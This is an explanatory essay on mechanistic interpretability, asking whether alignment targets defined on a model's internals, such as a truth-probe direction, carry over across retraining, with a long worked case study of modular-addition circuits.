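# Do different AI models learn the same mechanisms? Universality and alignment targets that name a model's internals

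## What it means for a target to name a mechanism, and why retraining threatens it

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. It requires a target, which is a condition the system has to meet. Most targets concern the model's outputs, for example that it should answer correctly or decline to help with a weapon. A mechanism-based target sets a condition on what happens inside the model. The running example here is the target that a model's assertions must agree with its own internal signal of truth.

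Such targets come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Developers usually turn a text predictor into an assistant by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Where the raters know the answer, a model that has learned to state the truth gets the same rewards as one that has learned to state whatever raters accept. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, criticizes this kind of training more generally for giving little insight into whether a model has taken on the desired values or only imitates them. Developers could use an internal signal of truth to tell the truthful model from the other on questions that no rater can check. More ambitious schemes also name a mechanism, such as finding a model's internal search procedure and pointing it at a goal the developers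 choose.

All of this assumes that there is a mechanism researchers can find, but developers keep retraining, fine-tuning and replacing their models. A target is portable if it still picks out the intended mechanism after such changes. Whether a target is portable depends on how similar different networks are internally and on how the target refers to the mechanism.

### Activations, features, circuits

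A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations, and they change with every input. The weights, which training sets, stay put. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds two things to the vector at position $i$. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

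$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The term $f$ comes from a feed-forward network, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle of that operation are the neurons, or hidden units. Since every layer only adds to $h$, researchers call the running total the residual stream.

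A feature is a property of the input that shows up in the activations. Rai and colleagues suggest that, given the token "dog", a model might extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identified features with directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A feature's strength is calculated by multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding up the results. Combinations matter because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. That features are directions is a working assumption with known exceptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) points to language models that represent the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which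 no single direction captures.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, one circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheel features from the lower part of an image patch with window features from the upper part.

For the truth example, the usual tool is a linear probe. A researcher feeds the model many statements she already knows to be true or false, records an activation vector $h$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. The vector $w$ is only a candidate truth direction because, as Naseem notes, a probe detects information in the activations whether or not the model uses it.

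To learn whether the model uses a component, researchers have to intervene on it. Rai and colleagues describe the standard procedure, activation patching, as three runs. In the clean run, the model gets "The capital city of France is" and predicts Paris. In the corrupt run, it gets the same prompt about Italy and predicts Rome. In the patch run, it gets the France prompt, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the Italy run. If the preference for Paris over Rome collapses, the model needed that component for its answer. The reverse experiment puts a France activation into the Italy run to test how far that component alone can restore the Paris answer.

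Ablation is similar to patching but cruder. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zero or with an average. The component may never output zero in normal use, so if the model does badly after zeroing, the reason may be only that the change put it in a state that never occurred in training.

### Universality, strong and weak

These tools describe one network at a time. Extending their findings to other networks relies on the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues stated as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal, since they had seen only a couple of low-level features recur across vision networks.

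They also wrote that if the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". In between, part of the knowledge would carry over and researchers would have to learn the rest afresh. The same range of outcomes applies to mechanism-based targets, from a developer writing the truth target once to her starting over with each release.

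Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. The strong form says that all similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits, while the weak form says only that their solutions share underlying principles, which each model implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one in small networks trained on a family of algebra tasks, and concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand others.

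Weak universality is a reason to expect the next model to have a signal related to the truth signal, but it doesn't establish that the two are the same in the respects the target depends on. What counts as the same is also debatable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that models can share one algorithm at the level of the whole network even when their low-level mechanisms vary, so two researchers could look at the same pair of models and disagree about whether the mechanism recurred.

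### The changes a target has to survive

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) separates several questions that the universality hypothesis combines: whether mechanisms recur across training settings, model sizes, architectures, and languages or kinds of data. For alignment targets, it helps to divide the questions slightly differently.

Fine-tuning, the mildest change, continues training an existing network's weights on new material. Changing the seed means training again from different random weights, with the same data and design. New data may change which features are worth having. A larger model usually has more layers and longer vectors, so a direction of 512 numbers from a smaller model cannot be applied to its activations. A new architecture may lack the relevant kind of part. For example, Mamba, a language-model design without attention heads, has hardly any counterpart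 to a transformer's feed-forward neurons, according to Wang and colleagues.

As the same group points out, changing a model's architecture also changes its random starting weights, because two networks of different shapes cannot begin from identical weights. The same is true of changing its size. A way of referring to a mechanism that breaks under a new seed will therefore also break under a new size or architecture, so the seed is the right place to begin.

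### Swapping two neurons

Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output $y$. The units apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \quad y = 2h_1 - 3h_2$$

Suppose $x$ is positive when a statement is true. At $x = 4$ the hidden units hold $(4, 0)$ and the output is 8. At $x = -1$ they hold $(0, 1)$ and the output is $-3$. Now exchange the two units, along with the weights going in and out of them:

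$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad y = -3h_1 + 2h_2$$

At $x = 4$ the hidden units hold $(0, 4)$ and the output is 8 again; at $x = -1$ they hold $(1, 0)$ and the output is $-3$. The two networks give the same output on every input. Yet a target that requires "hidden unit 1 is active whenever the output is positive" holds for the first network and fails for the second on every input with a positive output.

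Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the general form. Write a two-layer network as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. Then

$$W_2 P^{-1}\,\sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^{-1} P\,\sigma(W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

The first step works because reordering a list before applying the same function to each entry gives the same result as reordering it afterward. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten units. Attention heads can also be reordered. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists the exchange of complete heads among a transformer's symmetries, and a layer with twelve heads has about 479 million orderings.

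Training is as likely to produce the reordered network as the original. The programmer draws the starting weights for every unit in a layer from the same random distribution, so any starting point and its reordered version are equally likely. Ordinary training then treats all the units in a layer alike, so a reordered start leads to a finish reordered in the same way. If a feature sits at unit 1 in one run, it is equally likely to sit at any of the $n$ positions in the next. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early comparison of separately trained networks, therefore concluded that units must be matched up before anything is compared. The argument applies to a unit's index within a layer but not to the layer number. Layers work in sequence and cannot trade places so freely, so a target that names "around the middle of the network" is more likely to survive retraining than one that names "neuron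 1,203".

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer to keep track of nested brackets. A hand-written design had assigned counting open brackets to head 0 of the first layer, but in the trained network the counting happened in head 2. Ablating head 2 did more damage than ablating any of the other seven heads.

### Rotating the residual stream

Hidden units can only be reordered (and, with ReLU, rescaled to some extent), because the function between the two matrices acts on each number separately, so mixing the numbers would change the results. No such function acts on the residual stream itself, so it can be transformed much more freely.

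Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which turns or reflects a space and leaves all lengths and angles as they were, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Multiply the token vectors at the bottom of the network by $Q$. Adjust every matrix that takes its input from the residual stream by $Q^\top$, and every matrix that adds to the stream by $Q$. A feed-forward block now computes

$$Qh + Q W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}} Q^\top Q h\big) = Q\big(h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}} h)\big)$$

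Inside the brackets, $Q^\top$ cancels $Q$, so the neurons hold the same numbers as before, and the result goes back into the stream in the new coordinates. The same cancellation happens in the attention heads. The last matrix, which turns the final vector into word probabilities, cancels the last $Q$, so every prediction stays the same.

Transformers also normalise the vector before each block, but the argument still holds for the common method, RMSNorm. *QuaRot* (2024), which sketches the theorem and credits it to Ashkboos and colleagues, explains that RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, which singles out one direction in the space. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one must first rewrite a LayerNorm model in an equivalent RMSNorm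 form.

A two-dimensional example shows how this affects a truth probe. If the truth direction is $(1, 0)$ and a true statement produces the activation $(3, 1)$, the probe's reading is 3. A quarter turn changes the activation to $(-1, 3)$ and the truth direction to $(0, 1)$, so the correct reading is still 3. But the old vector $(1, 0)$ now gives $-1$, and a monitor that still used it would flag a true statement as false. With hundreds of dimensions and a random rotation, the old vector would more likely give only noise close to zero.

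Training seems to use this freedom in Pythia-70m, a small open language model with 512 numbers in its residual stream. McCann compared nine copies of the model, each trained from a different seed, using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. An autoencoder fitted to one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than guessing their average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two spaces on one batch of activations, the share of variance the same autoencoder explained came within 0.025 of its share on the original seed. The fitted rotations looked statistically like random ones.

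That is about as clean a confirmation as one could ask for, but it comes from a single-author preprint on very small models. The preprint also reports that the dictionaries from different seeds match closely, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). A random rotation should have destroyed that match. Somebody should replicate the result before anyone relies on the claim that the rotation is random.

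*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that plain gradient descent respects the rotation symmetry exactly, while the widely used optimiser Adam does not, because it rescales each number separately. Training with Adam may therefore favour some coordinate systems over others. This does little to keep an old direction valid after retraining, because the axes can still come out in any order. Models trained from different seeds also differ somewhat in what they compute, so we should expect differences beyond rotation.

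### Why a descendant is easier than a stranger

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, and therefore its parent's coordinates. To leave them, the network would need a coordinated change nearly everywhere. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the computation stays exactly the same only if the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix share one rotation. Training doesn't push the weights in that direction, because the loss (the error that training reduces) is constant along such a rotation, so its gradient has no component there. If a single layer drifted away from the shared coordinates, later layers could not use its output, and the loss would rise. An independently trained model gets its coordinates from its own random start instead.

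This argument describes only a tendency, which long training can weaken. McCann reports that the same rotation account holds between checkpoints of a single training run, which suggests that a few hours of fine-tuning is quite different from a long continuation of pretraining. The mechanism can also change while the coordinates stay the same. Fine-tuning could leave the truth direction exactly where it was but change which statements activate it, or what the later layers do with it.

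### Four ways of referring to a mechanism

A target can refer to its mechanism by location, direction, recipe or causal role. The truth target looks different in each form (the layer and neuron numbers are invented).

| Refers by | The truth target in that form | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Neuron 1,203 in layer 14 must be active whenever the model asserts something | A new seed |
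| Direction | The layer-14 activation must have a positive product with the vector $v$ whenever the model asserts something | A new seed |
| Recipe | Fit a linear probe on this set of true and false statements; every assertion must get a positive score | A model in which the same data pick out a different property |
| Causal role | Assertions must agree with whatever internal quantity tracks what the model treats as true and, when altered, changes the conclusions it goes on to draw | A model with no such quantity |

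A recipe gets around the permutation and rotation problems because researchers rerun it on each new model to find the new coordinates. But it nearly always returns something, whether or not it has found the intended property. Bereska and Gavves warn that a probe's success may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn more than anything about the model. Even a good probe can pick up a different property that usually occurs alongside the intended one. Olah and colleagues raised this worry about comparisons between networks, with the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would fire on many of the same images but still be importantly different features. Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth could instead detect a feature for "most people would accept this". The two agree almost everywhere on a training set of common facts, but they differ on the very questions for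 which researchers wanted an internal signal. Even if careful experiments ruled out that other feature in the old model, rerunning the recipe on the new one does not repeat those experiments.

Identifying a mechanism by its causal role comes closest to what developers care about, but it takes the most work, because someone has to decide in advance which effects count and then do the patching. It also provides a way to recognise the mechanism but not a way to find it, so in practice a recipe would have to propose candidates and a causal test would have to confirm them.

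When a model changes, whether a mechanism recurs is a separate question from whether anyone can find it again. In the rotated network, the truth signal is fully intact, but the old vector no longer detects it. In another model, a newly fitted probe might score well on a truth signal that no later layer still uses. A probe that fails to transfer is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is gone, and a probe that succeeds is weak evidence that the model still uses it.

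## Modular addition: two circuits or one algorithm

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether separately trained networks learn one mechanism for modular addition or several, partly because they disagree about what counts as a single mechanism. The task is a standard test case in interpretability. Its mathematics is well understood, and the networks that learn it are small enough for researchers to analyze completely. If separately trained networks shared a mechanism on any task, one would expect them to share one here.

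The task is to compute $(a+b) \bmod n$, the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $n$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6. It gives each possible answer $c$ from 0 to $n-1$ a score, called a logit, and outputs the $c$ with the highest logit.

### Adding on a circle

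Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. Such a network learns a vector for each number, called its embedding. In the trained network, the embeddings arranged the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/n$:

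$$E_a = (\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a)$$

With $k=1$, the numbers go round the circle once in order, as on a clock face. With $k=14$, each number sits 14/113 of the circle past the previous one, so the numbers go round 14 times.

The network then combines the two points into one whose angle is the sum of theirs. Call the two angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The usual trigonometric identities then give the coordinates of the new point:

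$$\big(\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,\ \ \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta\big) = \big(\cos(\alpha+\beta),\ \sin(\alpha+\beta)\big)$$

On the clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where 1 sits, so adding angles gives the remainder without a separate step.

To read off the answer, the network turns the combined point back by each candidate $c$ and measures how close it comes to angle zero:

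$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

On a single circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. At frequency 14, adding eight moves a candidate 112/113 of a full turn, so a candidate eight too high scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the candidate eight too high scores about 1.4, because it lands far from the correct answer on some of the other circles.

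The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with that sum reduced the network's error. Ablating the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, and ablating all the others slightly improved performance.

### Two accounts of the same shuffles

Modular addition is the simplest case of a wider task involving groups. In mathematics, a group is a set of actions that one can chain together and undo, such as turning a dial or shuffling cards. The network receives two actions and has to output the single action that has the same effect as one followed by the other.

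Chughtai and colleagues generalised the circle algorithm to every finite group. In their account, the network maps each action $a$ to a matrix $\rho(a)$, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining actions. It computes $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$ and scores each candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is greatest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are two-dimensional rotations and the trace is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is Nanda and colleagues' formula apart from the factor of 2.

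Each group has a fixed set of irreducible representations, basic systems of matrices that play the role frequencies play in modular addition. Across seven groups, two architectures and four seeds each, Chughtai and colleagues found the same algorithm every time, but the networks used different representations. They also compared 50 seeds on the group of 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Most of these networks learned two representations, often the one-dimensional "sign" and the four-dimensional "standard" one, but some learned different ones or more than two. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than plain feed-forward networks. The researchers concluded that these results support weak universality and count against the strong form.

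Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up for shuffles of five and six cards in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found neurons that track cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all shuffles that move the card in one given position to another given position.

Suppose we want to know whether two shuffles in a row will move a card from position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves the card to some intermediate position, and the second moves whatever card is in a particular position to position 1. The card arrives only if those two positions match. In Stander and colleagues' example, the first shuffle adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input, depending on where it leaves the card. The second adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the position it draws from. The two contributions cancel exactly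 when the positions match, so if the neuron is active after the ReLU, the card has not arrived. The ReLU cuts off negative sums, which a partner neuron with the signs reversed covers. Twenty-five start-and-finish pairs are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

The two teams do agree on one part, as both found neurons that track whether a shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. For example, a neuron might get +1 from the left shuffle if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse from the right shuffle. It fires only when the left shuffle is even and the right one is odd, so the product is odd whenever it fires. Stander and colleagues found at least two such neurons in every network they trained.

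Stander and colleagues otherwise rejected the matrix account, and they used causal experiments to test the properties of their own circuit. They report that explaining the disagreement took "extensive effort". If they are right, a target that required the network to multiply matrices would have named a mechanism absent even from the network in which researchers thought they had found it. This danger is different from the ones that retraining poses.

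### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can learn different methods for modular addition. They called the method described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. It combines the inputs by multiplying a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because the network computes the attention weights from the input and then multiplies vectors by them. Zhong and colleagues asked what happens if attention is constant, so that it can only add the two embeddings.

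Networks trained this way modulo 59 still reached perfect accuracy. Their method, the Pizza, works with the midpoint of the two embeddings, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same total modulo $n$ have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can tell the total from the line. The line's angle is half of the one it needs. To double it, the network can use the fact that $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and it can build an absolute value from two ReLU units, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The two methods give these logits:

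$$\text{Clock: } \cos w_k(a+b-c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

On a clock face of radius 1, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1, lies in the same direction but at a distance of 0.71, so this pair gives a stronger signal. The method fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, it can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. A circle with an odd number of positions, such as 59, has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal. The network compensates by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

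Zhong and colleagues distinguished the methods with two measurements. The first compares how the logits respond to small changes to the embedding of $a$ and to that of $b$. The two responses should be identical in the Pizza, because it uses only the sum of the embeddings. The similarity was 99.4% in their example network with constant attention and 33.4% in the one with ordinary attention. The second measurement, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the correct answer's logit depends mostly on $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

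They then trained networks with a range of attention levels, from constant to fully learned. In one-layer networks, the measurements changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to run both methods in parallel on different circles.

These comparisons cover only networks whose embeddings formed circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left these for later work, so their evidence for two methods came from a minority of the networks they trained.

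### Approximate cosets

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split a problem with a large modulus into several with small ones. For example, when $n = 91 = 7 \times 13$, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13 must be 10. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, here a set of evenly spaced numbers (3, 10, 17 and so on for the first), and 10 is the only number below 91 in both.

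A network cannot do exactly this modulo 59 or 113, because both are prime and can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate cosets. A neuron with frequency $f$ responds almost identically to numbers that are near each other on its circle, although they may be far apart in counting order. For a prime $n$, neighbours on the circle differ by a step $d$ for which $d \times f$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$. An approximate coset is a run of such neighbours.

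Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network relied on the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For frequency 17 the step is 7, because $7 \times 17 = 119$, which is one more than twice 59. For frequency 3 the step is 20, and for frequency 44 it is 4 (going round in the opposite direction). Suppose the correct total is 30. Going two steps each way gives three approximate cosets:

- Frequency 17: 16, 23, 30, 37, 44
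- Frequency 3: 49, 10, 30, 50, 11
- Frequency 44: 22, 26, 30, 34, 38

Only 30 is in all three sets. A real neuron responds to a wider set, most strongly at its centre, and the network adds up the responses instead of taking a strict intersection. The abstract algorithm chooses a modest number of frequencies, builds neurons for each that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer, and adds up their responses. On this view, Clocks, Pizzas and plain feed-forward networks implement the same algorithm differently, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. An exact coset is a special case of an approximate one, so McCracken and colleagues also count Stander and colleagues' card-shuffling circuits as support. They conjecture that the same will hold for every group, but they have not tested the groups between those used in modular addition and card shuffling.

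How many frequencies does the algorithm need? Suppose a network uses $m$ frequencies, chosen at random and weighted equally. The correct answer then gets a logit of $m$. McCracken and colleagues derive that, with probability at least $\rho$, every wrong answer falls short of this by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 59$, a 90% chance of success ($\rho = 0.9$) and a margin of one tenth ($\delta = 0.1$), the numerator is $8.155 + 3.219 = 11.374$ and the denominator is $3.447 - 1 = 2.447$, so $m$ must exceed about 4.65. Five frequencies are enough, and every wrong answer scores at least 0.5 below the correct answer's 5. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of $n$, increasing the modulus a thousandfold, to 59,000, raises the requirement to only eleven frequencies.

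The proof is closer to a heuristic than a strict derivation. It assumes random frequencies and equal weights, and it uses an approximation of the cosine that McCracken and colleagues call "quite bad" for some values. The last step also uses a rough approximation of the factorial function, without which the same calculation gives four frequencies instead of five. The prediction that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of $n$ matters more than the exact figure, and it held up well when they trained networks on moduli ranging from single digits to several thousand.

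The one large exception is feed-forward networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use every available frequency (29 for $n = 59$). Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues found this change but say they don't know why it happens.

The theory also assumes that each neuron in the first layer has a single frequency and adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$. McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons in feed-forward networks of up to four layers with fitted waves of this kind, and accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. Deeper layers of transformers needed additional terms that depend on $a+b$. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own does not always learn a single frequency. This is compatible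 with the results for whole networks, where researchers have observed single-frequency neurons, but it means that training on modular addition does not guarantee them.

### A disc and a torus

The same group went back to the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, took all the first-layer neurons with a given frequency and looked at the shape that their inputs trace out over every pair $(a,b)$. They write the input of one neuron, before the ReLU, as

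$$\cos(w_k a + \phi^L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi^R)$$

where the phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ set which values of $a$ and $b$ excite the neuron most. If the two phases are equal, the expression becomes

$$(\cos w_k a + \cos w_k b)\cos\phi - (\sin w_k a + \sin w_k b)\sin\phi$$

Each neuron mixes the same two quantities, the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$, so the activations fill a flat disc however many neurons there are. The Pizza's midpoints lie in this same disc. If the phases differ, the neurons need four quantities, the sine and cosine of both $a$ and $b$. These describe a position on two circles, which together make a torus, the surface of a doughnut. One can still tell $a$ and $b$ apart on the torus, whereas the disc keeps only the sum of their vectors. Adding the two sines together and the two cosines together flattens the torus into the disc.

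In each of the released Pizza and Clock networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, as expected for a disc. Nobody had reported a disc in the Clock network before. A torus appeared only in a feed-forward network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. The torus needed four directions, each accounting for about a quarter of the variation. Both shapes are enough to solve the task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network whose neurons have independent phases gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the network gets wider.

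Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair $(a,b)$ activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the constant-attention and learned-attention networks differed by 0.034, and each differed from the side-by-side network by at least 0.17. The researchers conclude that the Clock, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice".

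I think they have shown that Zhong and colleagues, in the original description of the Clock network, were wrong to say that its attention layer passes on the finished angle sum. The first-layer neurons form the disc of a simple vector sum, which they would not do if the attention layer had already computed the angle sum. Later stages of the network build the circle.

The two kinds of network still differ. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied Zhong and colleagues' test of how the logits respond to each embedding, constant and learned attention were 0.775 apart, and the greatest distance between any two of their four network types was about 1.35. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the two attention types as "very close to each other under all metrics". They also report that some neurons in the learned-attention networks have an additional term that depends on $a+b$,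 which suggests that attention does part of the multiplying, if only weakly.

Their theorem also excludes the Clock by assumption. It starts from neurons that add something depending on $a$ to something depending on $b$, but neurons in a true Clock would receive waves in $a+b$, which can't be written as such a sum. Evidence against the Clock must therefore come from how well the assumed form fits trained networks. The theorem further assumes that the left and right phases follow the same distribution and vary continuously, and it gives a disc only if the two phases match perfectly in every neuron. With a slight mismatch, the shape strictly has four dimensions, two of them very faint. Learned attention produces somewhat more mismatch than constant attention, so the difference between disc and torus is one of degree. All of these experiments used $n = 59$.

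### Three targets for an adding network

Even a network that only does addition can have a mechanism-based target. Nanda and colleagues found that their network first memorised its training pairs and only later switched to the circle method. Both methods give correct answers on the training pairs, so a developer who could check only those pairs might require that the network's answers come from a general method of addition and not from a memorised table. This is a small-scale version of requiring that a model's assertions come from its own signal of truth.

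She could write this target in terms of neurons, for example by requiring that neuron 0 of the feed-forward layer keep responding at frequency 42, as it does in Nanda and colleagues' network. This fails when the network is trained from a different seed because, as the two-neuron example showed, training is equally likely to put that role in any other neuron in the layer.

A target that names frequencies would also fail because of a similar symmetry, even though frequencies do not depend on how anyone numbers the neurons. Such a target might say that accuracy drops to chance when researchers remove frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Relabeling every number by doubling it modulo 113 keeps sums correct, since $2a + 2b = 2(a+b)$, but a circle with frequency 14 in the new labels has frequency 28 in the old ones. An untrained network treats all labels alike, so with a random choice of training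 pairs it is equally likely to learn either frequency. Other multipliers connect all 56 frequencies in the same way. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them, and no reason to expect another training run to produce the same five.

Which frequencies a network ends up using seems to depend on its random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares the process to a lottery. Memana summarises the theory as a competition between frequencies that depends on how strong each one is at the start and how well its phases line up.

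The symmetry makes all frequencies equal only if $n$ is prime. For $n = 66$, McCracken and colleagues found that networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others. For the five-card shuffles, the sign representation also turned up far more often than some others. A target that named one of these more common frequencies or representations would still apply after many changes of seed, but a developer could not count on that.

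The target can also fail in networks where every frequency recurs. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports two-layer networks whose neurons spread evenly over all the frequencies. Frequency 14 is always present in such a network, but it is one of many, and the network may not depend on it. A target that relies on ablation works only if the feature recurs with the same importance.

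A recipe that researchers can apply to each new network works better. They can apply a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the network's weights and remove whichever frequencies are strongest. This recipe finds the circles in both Clocks and Pizzas. But it should not fix the number of frequencies in advance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a network, trained with a different learning rule, that depends on its leading frequencies just as an ordinary network does but spreads that dependence over more of them.

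Finally, she could name the abstract algorithm and require that the network combine votes from approximate cosets. McCracken and colleagues' evidence suggests that networks still meet this target with new seeds, different kinds of attention and added layers. The target also distinguishes the algorithm from a memorised table, which wouldn't be expected to contain neurons with regular waves.

The abstract description is enough to tell addition from memorisation, but it doesn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, which respond differently to damage. Zhong and colleagues reduced each of their two example networks to its three main circles. The Clock network still got every answer right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it dropped to zero at particular values of $a-b$. A developer worried about how a network fails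 when damaged, or about which inputs it handles least reliably, would need a target that distinguishes the two.

### A discovery or a coarser description

One can read the unification as a discovery. McCracken and colleagues' account made predictions that could have failed. The number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to $n$, and replacing the neurons with fitted waves might have ruined the accuracy. The account also led them to discover the disc in the Clock network, which earlier researchers had missed in a publicly available file. They report that the account explains the strange non-circular embeddings as well. Using Fourier transforms, they found that the lines and loops in these embeddings came from plotting waves of two different frequencies against each other. If so, many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside use the same ingredients as the rest.

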